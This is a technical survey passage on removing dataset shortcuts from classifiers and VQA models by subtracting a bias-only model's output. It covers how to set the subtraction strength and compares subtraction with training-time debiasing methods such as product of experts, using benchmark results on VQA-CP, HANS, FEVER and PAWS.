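But this comparison requires training the network again on VQA v2, a practice Teney and colleagues had already objected to. VQA v2 pairs each question with two pictures that have different answers, which makes "yes" and "no" about equally likely, so a method that reverses answer frequencies has little to reverse. With UpDn and sum fusion, yes/no accuracy on VQA v2 is 82.51%, slightly higher than the base network's 81.18%. The 13-point loss appears only when the network trained on VQA-CP is tested on questions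 from the same distribution as its training data.

Niu and Zhang showed how different the two training sets are by comparing the loss of the full output with the loss of the subtracted output on each training example. On VQA-CP v2, the subtraction made the loss at least 19 times as large for 9.6% of examples, compared with only 0.4% on VQA v2.

The random-picture method and counterfactual VQA with S-MRL score almost the same on the VQA-CP test, at 55.37% and 55.05%. On held-out training data, they score 54.24% and 57.86%. Counterfactual VQA therefore gives up less accuracy on the held-out data for a similar test score, although the two methods use different base networks.

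Teney and colleagues also complain that VQA-CP has no official validation set and that researchers therefore tune their methods on the test set. Counterfactual VQA is less exposed to this problem than most methods because it learns c from the training data.

### Tests without reversed answers

Later tests keep the natural training data and look for examples that break its usual patterns. Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, searched VQA v2 for simple rules that predict an answer from a few words and objects. For example, when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the picture contains a racket, the answer in the training data is "tennis" 98% of the time. The rule fails when the question asks what sport the field in the background is for and the answer is soccer. Their test, VQA-CE, has 63,298 counterexamples, for which every applicable rule gives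 the wrong answer.

UpDn scores 33.91% on these counterexamples. RUBi lowers this to 32.25%, and Learned-Mixin with the entropy penalty raises it to 34.26%. On VQA-CP, the same two methods improve UpDn's score by about 4 and 12 points, respectively. Over the whole VQA v2 validation set, each lowers its score by about two points.

About 90% of the rules that Dancette and colleagues found combine words with objects in the picture. A question-only branch can't represent these rules. In counterfactual VQA, the joint branch would learn them, and the subtraction keeps that branch's output.

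GQA-OOD tests for question shortcuts in another dataset by separating out the questions whose correct answer is rare for their type. In *Generative Bias for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2022), RUBi raises UpDn's accuracy on these questions from 42.13% to 43.37% but lowers its overall accuracy from 46.87% to 45.85%. Learned-Mixin with the entropy penalty scores lower than UpDn on both measures.

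*Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2022) introduces nine test sets built from VQA v2. Each contains questions whose answers are rare given a particular cue, such as the question's opening words, a keyword, an object in the picture or a combination of these. Learned-Mixin with the entropy penalty improved on UpDn in only a few of the nine.

None of the three comparisons that include RUBi or Learned-Mixin applies the subtraction to them, so these results concern methods that delete the question branch and are only indirect evidence about counterfactual VQA. But counterfactual VQA trains its branches in much the same way and showed its largest gains on the same test, so there is little reason to expect those gains to carry over.

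### Later versions

Niu and Zhang concede that many debiasing methods assume very different or even reversed test data, and are therefore useful only where the test distribution "is known in advance". In their own results for counterfactual VQA, subtraction raises the trained network's score from 37.10% to 55.05% on VQA-CP but lowers it from 63.22% to 60.94% on VQA v2, so a user has to choose which kind of test data to favor.

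To avoid choosing, they train a new, ordinary S-MRL network on a mixture of two targets, the correct label and the subtracted output of counterfactual VQA. When the full output fits a training example much better than the subtracted output does, they suspect a shortcut and give the subtracted output more weight. The new network needs no extra branches at test time and scores 55.17% on VQA-CP and 63.40% on VQA v2.

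On the held-out VQA-CP data, overall accuracy rises from 57.86% to 59.96%. But the new network has learned the reversal from its teacher, so its yes/no accuracy there is still only 66.81%, compared with 90.79% on the test set.

Vosoughi and colleagues want to remove bias from the picture as well as from the question. Their method, possible-worlds VQA, keeps the three branches and introduces a new fusion function:

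h = [α · log P + log(σ(zv)σ(zk) + σ(zq)σ(zk) + σ(zq)σ(zv))] / (α + 1)

Here P is the same product as in harmonic fusion, and α is an exponent, not the subtraction strength. The question's part of log P again cancels in the subtraction, so the question affects the result only through the second logarithm. The paper gives two versions of the subtracted term. One replaces only the joint score with a constant, so subtracting it would remove the direct contributions of both the question and the image. The other also replaces the image score, as counterfactual VQA does, so the image's direct contribution remains.

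With S-MRL, possible-worlds VQA reaches 60.26% on VQA-CP v2, five points more than counterfactual VQA, and 61.25% on VQA v2. Accuracy on number questions rises from 21.50% to 59.13%, which more than accounts for the overall improvement, while yes/no accuracy falls slightly, to 88.09%. Earlier methods did poorly on number questions, but inverted guessing reaches 49.30% on them without a picture. On the "other" questions, where guessing doesn't help, accuracy rises from 45.61% to 45.99%.

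## How strongly should the bias be subtracted?

Counterfactual VQA fixes the subtraction strength at 1, but with sum fusion it becomes biased against answers that were common in training. A strength of 1 can therefore be too high, even though it looks natural in the formula.

### A sweep of the strength

Suppose a task has two equally common labels and two features, a shortcut and a real feature. In training, the shortcut points to the correct label 90% of the time and the real feature does so 75% of the time. Among examples with the same label, the two features are independent. On the log-odds scale, the shortcut contributes log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 and the real feature log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10, each with a plus or minus sign depending on the label it points to. An accurate full model outputs the sum of the two contributions, while an accurate bias-only model outputs only the shortcut's.

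Subtracting the bias-only model at strength α leaves a weight of 2.20 · (1 − α) on the shortcut and 1.10 on the real feature. When the two features disagree, the one with the larger weight determines the prediction. When α is above 1.5, the shortcut's weight is below −1.10, so the prediction is always the opposite of what the shortcut indicates.

| Subtraction strength | Prediction follows | Accuracy if the shortcut is right 90% of the time | 50% of the time | 10% of the time |
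|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | The shortcut | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | The real feature | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Above 1.5 | The opposite of the shortcut | 10% | 50% | 90% |

In the last column, over-subtraction scores 90%, while a predictor that relies on the real feature scores 75%. The higher score comes entirely from the shortcut, as it did for inverted guessing on VQA-CP.

The limits depend on whether we subtract logits or probabilities. If we subtract probabilities, the prediction follows the real feature only when the subtraction strength is between about 0.63 and 1.16. A strength of 1.3 is therefore harmless with logits but reverses the shortcut with probabilities. In real data, some inputs have stronger evidence than others, so accuracy changes gradually instead of jumping at two points.

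### The tuning data decide the answer

Tuning the strength on data like the training data leads to a value below 0.5, where the score reaches its maximum of 90%. Zero scores as well as any other value in that range, so this tuning gives no reason to subtract at all. Tuning on reversed data leads to a value above 1.5. Each search finds a strength that suits test data like the data used for tuning.

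Let q be the share of cases in which the shortcut will be right when the model is in use. The three rows of the table then score q, 75% and 1 − q, so relying on the real feature is best when q is between 25% and 75%. The prior correction from Bayes' rule gives the exact strength for this example:

α = 1 − log(q / (1 − q)) / 2.20.

This comes to 0 when q is 90%, 0.61 when it is 70%, 1 when it is 50% and 2 when it is 10%. Subtracting at full strength therefore amounts to assuming that the shortcut will carry no information. That may be sensible, but the training data can't confirm it.

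Tuning the subtraction strength on VQA-CP or on Xu and colleagues' Hard set would favor subtracting too much, because reversing the shortcut raises the score on both.

Ordinary held-out data can replace a balanced set if the bias-only model is well calibrated. In the example, one held-out case in ten breaks the shortcut. Dividing each case's weight by the probability that the bias-only model assigns to the correct label makes these exceptions count nine times as much as the other cases, and the weighted accuracy then estimates the one in the 50% column. The estimate is noisy because 1,000 held-out cases contain only about 100 exceptions. This method still assumes that a balanced set resembles the intended use.

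### Matching the sharpness of two outputs

Niu and colleagues assume that the subtracted output should be about as sharp as the full output, concentrating its probability on the leading answers to a similar degree, because otherwise one of the two terms would dominate the difference. They fit their constant c by minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues adapt the rule to separately trained models by choosing the strength that brings the scaled bias-only output closest to the full model's output on validation data. The rule is still in use, and *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* applies it to a network with a gender-only branch.

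This fit doesn't use the correct labels, so it avoids the pull towards zero. In the two-class example with logits, it gives a strength of exactly 1 when the target is the full model's output. The full model gives the shortcut's label a probability of 96% when the real feature agrees and 75% when it doesn't. The average across examples is 90%, the same as the bias-only model's probability.

The fitted strength also depends on how much the full model uses the shortcut. If the full model ignores it, the average falls to 60% and the fitted strength to 0.18. The right value is zero, but the fit stays above that because both features are usually right and so usually agree. A strength of 0.18 is too small to change any prediction, whereas a fixed strength of 1 would make every prediction the opposite of the shortcut's and give 10% accuracy on data like the training data.

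The rule can't account for where the model will be used. It returns the same strength whether or not the shortcut still works in deployment.

Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues compared subtraction at the fitted strength with plain subtraction, which presumably means a strength of 1. They applied both to ordinary BERT and to a BERT trained with confidence regularisation, which makes the full model less confident on examples that the bias-only model confidently gets right.

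| Accuracy (%) | MNLI | HANS | FEVER development set | FEVER Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fitted strength | 84.78 | 68.08 | 86.47 | 58.02 |
| BERT, no fitting | 84.12 | 70.46 | 85.96 | 61.31 |
| Regularised BERT, fitted strength | 84.92 | 70.99 | 80.74 | 61.59 |
| Regularised BERT, no fitting | 84.53 | 72.49 | 67.41 | 61.42 |

For ordinary BERT, the rule seems too restrictive. Dropping it gains between two and three and a half points on the shifted test sets and loses less than one on the ordinary ones. Half of the pairs in HANS are entailments, so the gain there does not come from simply reversing the shortcut. For the regularised model, dropping the rule lowers the score on ordinary FEVER claims by 13 points and gains nothing on Symmetric. The theory predicts this double correction when a full model already relies less on the shortcut.

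Their other method fuses the two outputs before subtracting, and the fitted number is the constant that stands in for an absent input. Leaving this constant unfitted has the opposite effect. On PAWS, a shifted test set for paraphrase detection, ordinary BERT scores 31.34 both with unfitted subtraction and with no subtraction. Fitting the constant raises the score only to 31.96.

Niu and colleagues suggest that the rule failed for Learned-Mixin because the constant in that method multiplies the question's score, whereas c is itself an answer score.

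### Searching, or fixing the number in advance

Wu, Huang and Wu (2025), in *Beyond Spurious Signals*, search for the strength directly. They detect sarcasm and classify sentiment in social media posts that combine a picture with text. To get two bias-only outputs, they hide the meaningful parts of the text or the picture and run the same model on what remains. They subtract both sets of probabilities, each with its own strength between 0 and 1, and choose the pair of strengths that gives the best F1 score (a balance of false alarms and misses) on a validation set.

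That validation set comes from the same dataset as the training data, so an accurate full model should do best with strengths near zero. Wu and colleagues instead analyzed models they hadn't trained on the task, and the best values were about 0.4 and 0.2 for Qwen2-VL and between 0.1 and 0.5 for InternVL2.5. Such a model's biases come from other data, so they can cause errors on this dataset that the search detects. For a model trained on the dataset itself, the same search can favor strengths that leave the shortcut in place. Strengths of 1 were too high for both models, which Wu and colleagues attribute to possible over-correction.

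The simplest rule is to use a fixed strength, such as 1, which fits the examples of Xu and colleagues. In *context-aware decoding*, a language model answers a question with and without a supplied document, and the method subtracts the answer given without the document, which relies on memory alone. *AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) follows earlier work in setting the parameter of context-aware decoding to 1 for question answering and 0.5 for summaries. Because the method also adds the parameter to the full model's weight, these values correspond to strengths of one half and one third when the full model's weight is scaled to 1.

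### A strength for each input

Inputs without a shortcut need no correction. When labels are equally common, an ideal bias-only model gives them equal logits on such inputs, so subtracting those logits at any strength does not change the prediction. Problems arise when the bias-only model has learned something besides the shortcut, as with the claim about Svalbard.

Choosing a separate strength for each input doesn't solve the banana problem, because one number still scales the question's useful and misleading effects together. Restricting the candidate answers works better. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) describes a way to do this in models that read pictures and text, by keeping only words that are sufficiently likely under the full model. In the earlier example with a dog beside the green bananas, "dog" won after the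 subtraction even though the full model gave it less than a hundredth of the probability of "yellow". Dropping every answer with less than a tenth of the top answer's probability would remove "dog", and "green" would win.

Wang and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's output distributions with and without the document to set the subtraction strength for each word. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap, so the method subtracts little when they are similar. It needs no labels. They tested it on six question-answering datasets, including NQ-SWAP, whose documents contain a different name in place of the original answer. The model should follow the document.

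| Llama3-8B, accuracy (%) | TriviaQA | NQ-SWAP | Average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subtraction | 85.70 | 47.81 | 60.38 |
| Fixed parameter of 1 | 40.20 | 77.94 | 49.08 |
| Adaptive parameter | 82.50 | 62.34 | 62.53 |

The fixed parameter scores best on the test built to contradict the model's memory, but it does very badly on ordinary trivia, where memory and document mostly agree. The adaptive parameter keeps about half of that gain and nearly all of the accuracy on trivia. Across all the models tested, it scores an average of 2.41 points higher than no subtraction.

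Disagreement between the models is a poor guide to subtraction strength, however, when the full model has learned the shortcut. In the electric chair example, the two models' probabilities for SUPPORTS, 0.89 and 0.98, give a divergence of only about 0.03, but correcting the answer with logits requires a strength of 0.54. The more a full model follows a shortcut, the closer its output is to the bias-only output, and the less this rule subtracts. The rule suits a model that responds too weakly to its document, which is the problem Wang and colleagues aimed to solve.

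Two papers from 2026 use similar signals to set the strength of the subtraction. *Attention-Guided Reliability Scaling for Contrastive Decoding in Robust Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* subtracts the output for sound alone from the output for sound and video. For each word, it multiplies a base strength by a number between 0 and 1, which depends on how far the two outputs diverge and on the model's attention to the audio. *Look Clearly Before Answering* adapts the subtraction to how far a picture-based prediction diverges from one that approximates language habits alone.

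### Which side to trust

The size of a disagreement doesn't show who is right. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, make this precise for a language model with a document. Let L₀ be the log-odds of the correct answer over a wrong one from memory alone, and L₁ the log-odds with the document. They combine them as

(1 − τ) · L₀ + τ · L₁.

Setting τ = 1 leaves the document-based output unchanged. Lower values move the result back towards memory, and higher values are equivalent to subtracting memory at an ordinary strength of (τ − 1)/τ. The preferred answer flips at τ = L₀ / (L₀ − L₁). For the electric chair claim, L₀ is −3.89 and L₁ is −2.09, so it flips at τ = 2.16, which again corresponds to a strength of 0.54.

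If memory is right and the document is wrong, L₀ is positive and L₁ negative, and every τ above 1 makes the error worse. Jiang and colleagues conclude that no fixed τ above 1 is safe for both kinds of conflict. *CONCOR* (2026) makes a related comparison for pictures, between a word that the picture supports and a rival that it doesn't. Each word has a gap between its scores with the original picture and with an altered one. Subtraction helps the supported word only if its gap is larger than the rival's. If its gap is smaller, any positive strength does damage, and a higher strength does more.

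Jiang and colleagues therefore add a signal that sets the direction of the adjustment. If the model's top answer is more probable with the document than without it, their method subtracts memory, and otherwise it moves back towards memory. The divergence sets the size of the step. They tested each model on facts it reliably knew, paired with false documents. Existing methods got fewer than 6% of these exactly right. Theirs got 16% to 33%, without losing accuracy when the document was correct, though most false documents still misled the models.

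Confidence is the wrong signal for a shortcut, though, because shortcuts often produce high confidence, which is why they are a problem. The claim-only model is more confident about the electric chair than the full model is, so this rule would move the answer further towards the shortcut.

Wu and colleagues instead train a *router*, a classifier that decides for each post whether to subtract the text output, the picture output, both or neither. Its training labels depend on whether the bias-only outputs give the correct answer a clearly lower probability than the full model does. With a fine-tuned Qwen2-VL, adding the router to plain subtraction raised accuracy on sarcasm from 87.68% to 88.09%.

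The router rarely applies a correction. In the paper's breakdown of 2,409 posts, 569 needed some correction by this criterion, and the router sent 499 of those to the branch that applies none. In a larger system that also retrains the models, a perfect router would raise accuracy from 88.42% to 92.40%. But that router uses the correct answer to choose a branch, so part of the four-point gap depends on information that no real router could have.

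### Estimating the strength without labels

Unlabelled inputs from the intended use can be enough to find q. In the two-class example, the shortcut and the real feature point to the same label in a share 0.25 + 0.5 · q of inputs, provided that the real feature is still right 75% of the time and the two remain independent given the label. That share is 70% in training. If it is 50% among new inputs, q is 50% and the best strength is 1. If it is 30%, q is 10%, which means the shortcut has reversed.

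*Beyond Invariance* (Sun, 2022) does this in a general form by extending the repeated correction of Saerens and colleagues from label frequencies to the joint frequencies of label and shortcut. It then uses these estimates to correct the classifier's predictions. On image and text datasets and on chest X-rays, the method did better than ordinary training and than methods that try to make predictions independent of the shortcut. Unlike subtraction at a fixed strength of 1, it can keep using a shortcut where the shortcut still predicts the label.

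This method requires a record of the shortcut for the training examples, and a batch of new inputs before it can correct any of them. The estimate also assumes that the real feature is as reliable in the new data as it was in training. If it is less reliable, the two features agree less often, and the calculation wrongly attributes the drop in agreement to the shortcut.

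## Is it better than removing the bias during training?

Subtraction uses the bias-only model to correct the full model after training, while training-time debiasing uses it during training and usually discards it before testing. Some training-time methods are designed to produce exactly the same probabilities as subtraction, so the choice depends largely on how each performs when the models are imperfect.

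### Reweighting the examples

The simplest method gives more weight in the loss to examples where the shortcut points to the wrong label. For example, a true claim that contains "did not" counts for more than a false claim that contains it. Clark and colleagues weight each example by 1 − p_B(y), where p_B(y) is the bias-only model's probability for the correct label. Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues use 1 / p_B(y).

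For any input, the weighted loss is smallest when the trained model's probability for each label is proportional to the label's true probability times its weight. With the second kind of weight, that product is p(y | b, m) / p_B(y), which is also what subtracting log-probabilities at a strength of 1 gives, as Xiong and colleagues point out. The first kind leads to the same solution with two labels, because 1 − p_B(y) is then the other label's probability, but not with three.

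Clark and colleagues encountered this difference when they marked MNLI hypotheses with a label that was correct only 3% of the time. The bias-only model gives the marked label a probability of about 0.03 and each of the other two about 0.485. Full correction needs weights that differ by a factor of 16, but the weights 1 − p_B(y) differ by a factor of less than two. On test data with random marks, reweighting scored 70.4%, compared with 68.1% for no debiasing and 78.9% for a network trained with random marks.

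A cruder version drops every training example that the bias-only model gets right. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) tried this with a hypothesis-only model, and BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI fell from 84.5% to 65.5%.

### Product of experts

Product of experts keeps all the examples and changes the prediction that enters the loss. It multiplies the two models' probabilities, rescales them to add up to 1, and scores the result:

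q(y) = p_F(y) · p_B(y) / Σ p_F(k) · p_B(k), with a loss of −log q(y) for the correct label y.

This is the same as applying the softmax to log p_F + log p_B. Training changes only the full model's weights, and at test time the full model is used alone.

Each training step pushes the correct label's logit up in proportion to 1 − q(y). Suppose there are two labels and the full model gives each a probability of 0.5. In ordinary training, the push is 0.5 on every example. With product of experts, it is 0.05 when the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, and 0.95 when the bias-only model gives it 0.05. He et al. derive the two extremes. The gradient is zero when the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 1, so the full model learns nothing from that example. When the bias-only model gives every label the same probability, the gradient is the same as in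 ordinary training.

The product also penalises the full model for learning the shortcut. For example, 83% of the claims with "did not" have the label REFUTES. If the other labels are treated as one and both models give REFUTES a probability of 83% because of the phrase, the product gives it 96%. That is too high, and the loss on the other 17% of these claims pushes the full model's probability back towards 50%.

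The loss is smallest when q(y) equals p(y | b, m), which again makes the full model's output proportional to p(y | b, m) / p_B(y). Subtraction computes this quotient from two trained models, while product of experts trains one network to output it.

With perfect models, subtraction and product of experts would therefore agree. With imperfect models, they differ most when the full model makes little use of the shortcut. Subtraction works worst in this case because it subtracts a preference that the full model never had. Product of experts is meant to produce such a model, and its loss does not push the model to change.

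Training can also change which features the network learns in the first place, as it did with the shapes of the digits in Biased-MNIST.

Training can even fit the strength of the correction to each input, as Learned-Mixin does with its learned weight g. Clark and colleagues tested it on their version of MNLI in which a "0" or "1" at the end of the hypothesis shows whether the opening mark is reliable. The network learned a weight of almost exactly 0 for one ending and about 1.9 for the other. With random marks, its accuracy was 75.8%, compared with 71.9% for plain product of experts. On HANS, though, Learned-Mixin did worse, with 64.0% against 67.9%. The network can also set the weight near zero and absorb the shortcut itself, which happened on a reading-comprehension dataset. Clark and colleagues added an entropy penalty to prevent this, but they used the test sets to choose its size.

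Small gradients on easy examples have the same effect as less training data. He et al. measured this effect on SNLI, another inference dataset, by adding a word to each hypothesis. The word named the correct label in a chosen share of the training examples and was random in the remaining ones and in the test set. At a share of 90%, the accuracy of ordinary networks was about 20% lower than without the added word. Networks trained against a hypothesis-only model lost at most about 5%, but they started from a lower baseline because the hypothesis-only model also captures useful patterns, which weakens the training signal for the full model to learn them. At a share of 100%, the accuracy of every method fell to chance level.

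### Confidence regularisation

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych proposed confidence regularisation in 2020 to avoid losing accuracy on ordinary data. It changes the labels:

1. Train an ordinary network, the teacher.
2. For each training example, raise the teacher's probabilities to the power 1 − p_B(y), where y is the correct label, and rescale them to add up to 1.
3. Train a second network to reproduce these softened probabilities.

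Suppose the teacher's probabilities are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, with the correct label first. If the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the new targets are about 0.41, 0.32 and 0.28. If it gives that label only 0.1, they are 0.87, 0.10 and 0.03, almost unchanged. The second network is trained to be less confident where the shortcut works, but its top answer should stay the same, because raising the probabilities to a power doesn't change their order. So its target differs from the quotient that subtraction and product of experts share.

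### The head-to-head comparison

Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues compared subtraction with all three training methods, using the same BERT network and the same bias-only models throughout. The bias-only models are logistic regressions that use the three word-overlap features for language inference and paraphrase detection. For fact checking, they use the number of negation phrases, the 50 words and word pairs most closely tied to the labels, and the overlap in words and names between claim and evidence.

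For paraphrase detection, the models are trained on QQP, a set of question pairs from Quora. The shifted test set, PAWS, has 677 pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. Both test sets have many more pairs of one class than the other, so the scores are macro F1, the average of the two classes' F1 scores.

They tried two subtraction rules. The fused rule adds the outputs F and B, applies the log-sigmoid, and subtracts the same expression with a constant in place of F:

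log σ(F + B) − log σ(c + B).

The plain rule is F − c · B. Both fit c without labels by matching the sharpness of the two outputs. The table also shows the plain rule without that fitting, presumably with c = 1. Each figure is an average over five random seeds.

| | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | Symmetric | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.83 | 65.55 | 86.25 | 57.41 | 94.03 | 31.34 |
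| BERT, fused subtraction | 84.82 | 66.66 | 86.46 | 57.82 | 93.97 | 31.96 |
| BERT, plain subtraction | 84.78 | 68.08 | 86.47 | 58.02 | 93.81 | 35.12 |
| BERT, plain subtraction, not fitted | 84.12 | 70.46 | 85.96 | 61.31 | 93.41 | 44.44 |
| Reweighting | 84.84 | 66.96 | 82.53 | 60.73 | 93.10 | 44.16 |
| Product of experts | 84.21 | 69.86 | 85.45 | 60.92 | 93.23 | 43.97 |
| Product of experts, plain subtraction | 83.94 | 72.24 | 84.98 | 61.70 | 92.81 | 50.70 |
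| Confidence regularisation | 85.10 | 66.32 | 86.38 | 60.08 | 92.73 | 32.69 |
| Confidence regularisation, plain subtraction | 84.92 | 70.99 | 80.74 | 61.59 | 91.51 | 58.50 |

The fused rule has very little effect, probably because B appears in both of its terms and partly cancels. Plain subtraction at the fitted strength does better, but product of experts beats it on all three shifted test sets, by nearly nine points on PAWS. The paper's main table reports only these comparisons, which make training look clearly better.

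The gap closes in the unfitted results, which are in the appendix. There, subtraction from plain BERT scores slightly higher than product of experts on all three shifted sets, and the two differ by no more than about half a point on the ordinary sets. Without figures for the spread across seeds, this is best read as a tie, which is what one would expect from two methods with the same target.

Subtracting the bias-only model after training with product of experts raises accuracy on HANS from 69.86% to 72.24%, even though in theory this corrects for the bias twice. The breakdown by type of pair suggests that subtraction helps because the trained network still relies heavily on the shortcut. When the hypothesis copies an unbroken run of words from the premise but doesn't follow from it, plain BERT is right 10.6% of the time. Product of experts raises this only to 13.8%, and subtracting as well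 raises it to 19.8%. Some of these pairs would mislead a human reader too. For example, "The artist believed the scientists slept" doesn't entail "The artist believed the scientists", and even the combined method is right on only 1.2% of pairs of this form.

The combination scores about one point lower than plain BERT on each ordinary test set. Subtracting after confidence regularisation is riskier. It gives the best PAWS score in the table, 58.50, but lowers accuracy on ordinary FEVER claims from 86.38% to 80.74%. Confidence regularisation makes the full model least confident on examples where the shortcut is right, and the bias-only output is large on those examples, so even a modest subtraction can overturn a correct answer. The PAWS score also depends on the fitted subtraction strength, dropping to 42.21 without it.

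Small differences between training methods are unreliable. Reweighting scored higher than product of experts on HANS in Clark and colleagues' experiments, 69.2% to 67.9%, but lower here. Xiong and colleagues found a standard deviation of more than three points across seeds on HANS, both for plain BERT and for product of experts. Confidence regularisation scored 32.69 on PAWS in this study, which used a new bias-only model for it, and 55.4 in the original paper. The gains from subtraction are less affected by this kind of noise because they are measured on the same trained networks with and without the correction.

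### Why the fact-checking study ranked subtraction first

Xu and colleagues found that subtraction beat product of experts by more than eight points on Symmetric and nearly ten on Hard, before recalibration. Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues found that subtraction scored almost three points lower than product of experts on the same 717 Symmetric pairs.

The strength of the subtraction explains part of this. Xu and colleagues' examples are consistent with a strength of 1, and at that strength subtraction also performs as well as product of experts in the other study.

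The number of labels probably matters too. Xu and colleagues dropped NOT ENOUGH INFO, so subtraction only had to move the cutoff between two answers, which is what improves accuracy on Symmetric. With three labels, lowering the score for REFUTES can make the model predict NOT ENOUGH INFO, which is always wrong on this test.

Their bias-only model, a BERT network that reads the whole claim, was also much stronger. Such a model makes a bigger correction than a logistic regression can, but methods that remove the bias during training can use one too. In Xiong and colleagues' calibration experiments, product of experts with a claim-only model and all three labels scored higher on Symmetric than any subtraction from plain BERT in the table.

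The way Hard is constructed also favours subtraction over training with product of experts. Adversarial doesn't give subtraction that advantage, and the two methods were practically tied on it.

### When the bias-only model is a poor guide

Reweighting and product of experts both give less weight to examples that the bias-only model gets right, on the assumption that the full model gets them right for the same reason. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021) tested this assumption on MNLI and FEVER in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*. They took validation examples that both models classified correctly, deleted one word at a time, and recorded how much each deletion changed the logit of the correct label. This produced a profile of how much each model relied on each word. Two annotators compared the two models' profiles for 1,000 examples. Their judgements agreed closely with a simple similarity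 score, so the researchers used the score for the remaining examples.

On MNLI, with a hypothesis-only model as the bias-only model, the bias-only and full models relied on clearly different words in 1,723 of 5,381 examples (32%). On FEVER, with a very small version of BERT as the bias-only model, the share was close to half. In one MNLI example, the bias-only model chose "contradiction" mostly because of the word "never", while the full model also used the matching verb in the premise.

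Amirkhani and Pilehvar conclude that down-weighting such examples wastes training data. Their result counts equally against subtraction, which applies the same correction whether or not the full model used the shortcut. On FEVER, the full model relied on different words from the bias-only model most often for supported claims and least often for refuted ones, so a subtraction strength that suits "did not" may be too high for wording that points to SUPPORTS. They caution that a full model that relies on different words may be using a different shortcut.

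A bias-only model can also learn useful information. He et al. tried one that adds up the word representations in each sentence and ignores their order. It scores 81.2% on SNLI, which means that much of what it learned must be useful. Training BERT against it lowered ordinary accuracy from 90.8% to 84.7%. For a simpler network that also ignores word order, accuracy fell from 85.3% to 62.6%, because there was little else for it to learn. Subtraction is meant to produce the same quotient, so it would remove the same useful information.

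Poor calibration is easier to repair. Xiong and colleagues recalibrated the word-overlap model for MNLI before using it in product of experts. Accuracy rose from 68.1% to 70.7% on HANS and from 82.8% to 84.1% on ordinary MNLI, close to plain BERT's 84.2%. The word-overlap model had been overconfident, which made the original correction too strong on both kinds of data. Their hypothesis-only model was underconfident, and recalibrating it lowered accuracy on ordinary data from 83.2% to 82.7%.

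All their experiments used training methods, but the simpler of their two recalibrations also applies directly to subtraction. It divides a model's logits by a number T, the temperature, chosen so that the model's probabilities fit held-out labels. Dividing the bias-only model's logits by T before subtracting them is the same as subtracting them at a strength of 1/T. If both models need recalibrating, the strength becomes the full model's temperature divided by the bias-only model's. This sets the strength from ordinary labelled data without the pull towards zero, because each temperature depends on only one model. However, the temperatures don't show whether the full model uses the shortcut.

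### Shortcuts that nobody has identified

Several training methods replace the hand-made bias-only model with a weak one, either a network with little capacity or one trained on only a small part of the data. Such a network is expected to learn the easy patterns first. Xiong and colleagues used a network trained on a small part of the data in product of experts and reached 69.0% on HANS, slightly more than with hand-made features, but ordinary MNLI accuracy fell further, to 80.7%.

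One could also subtract a weak model's output at test time. But a weak model learns some of the real task along with the shortcuts, so subtracting its output can remove useful knowledge, as in the Svalbard example. A training method can partly recover from this, because the full model still trains on every example and can relearn what the loss has discounted. With subtraction at test time, no further training follows to restore what was removed.

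In *DBR*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) look for shortcuts inside the trained model instead. They measure how much each word influences its prediction, hide the most influential words, and train a new network to give similar outputs for the original and the masked text. Because an influential word may be legitimate evidence for the label, they hide words more often in examples where those words alone predict a label confidently. Accuracy on HANS rises from 62.4% to 68.6% with no loss on MNLI. In their table, reweighting and product of experts reach almost the same HANS score but lose three to four points on MNLI. On PAWS, the new method scores 41.8, well below reweighting's 57.4, though reweighting loses almost six points on QQP. They don't compare their method with subtraction.

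### Practical differences

The clearest advantage of subtraction is that it works on a model somebody else has trained. Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues downloaded three MNLI classifiers and applied the plain rule with their logistic regression. HANS accuracy rose from 56.7% to 60.6% for a BERT model, from 73.1% to 75.1% for RoBERTa-large and from 71.4% to 73.7% for BART-large. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI changed by at most 0.1 points. These gains required no retraining, but uncorrected RoBERTa-large already scores higher on HANS than BERT with both product of experts and subtraction.

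The same approach works for a model behind a commercial interface if it returns a score for every label. Training-time methods need the training data and access to the weights.

For a network the size of BERT, avoiding retraining saves little time. Training on MNLI once took Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues about 50 minutes on a single graphics card, although He and colleagues needed twice as many passes through the data when they trained against a bias-only model. Avoiding retraining saves more time when the full model is larger.

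Subtraction requires running the bias-only model for every prediction. A logistic regression adds almost no computation beyond extracting its features, but a claim-only BERT roughly doubles the total. Product of experts uses the bias-only model only during training, so only the main model runs at inference.

A user can also change the subtraction strength at any time, or set it to zero where the shortcut still works. A network trained with product of experts allows something similar if one keeps the bias-only model. Multiplying the two models' outputs, as in training, gives the prediction that training fitted to the ordinary data, but this requires running both models.

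### Methods that use group labels

Other methods require a label on each training example for the shortcut feature, such as whether a hypothesis contains a negation word. This label and the true label together divide the data into groups. Group-robust training then minimises the loss on the worst-performing group, so the many examples that fit the shortcut can't outweigh the few that don't.

Kavak and colleagues compare this approach with their own, which adds a penalty to the loss whenever predictions depend on the shortcut among examples with the same true label. They trained a small version of BERT on MNLI with negation words as the shortcut and measured accuracy in the worst-performing group. Ordinary training scored 61.6%, group-robust training 75.5% and the better version of their penalty 76.0%. An adversarial method, designed to remove all trace of the shortcut from the network's representation,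 scored 35.6%.

The comparison doesn't include subtraction. It would have been easy to add, because these records are enough to build a bias-only model by counting how often each label occurs with and without a negation word. The 14-point gain in the worst group can't be compared with the HANS results, which come from a different test and involve a different shortcut.

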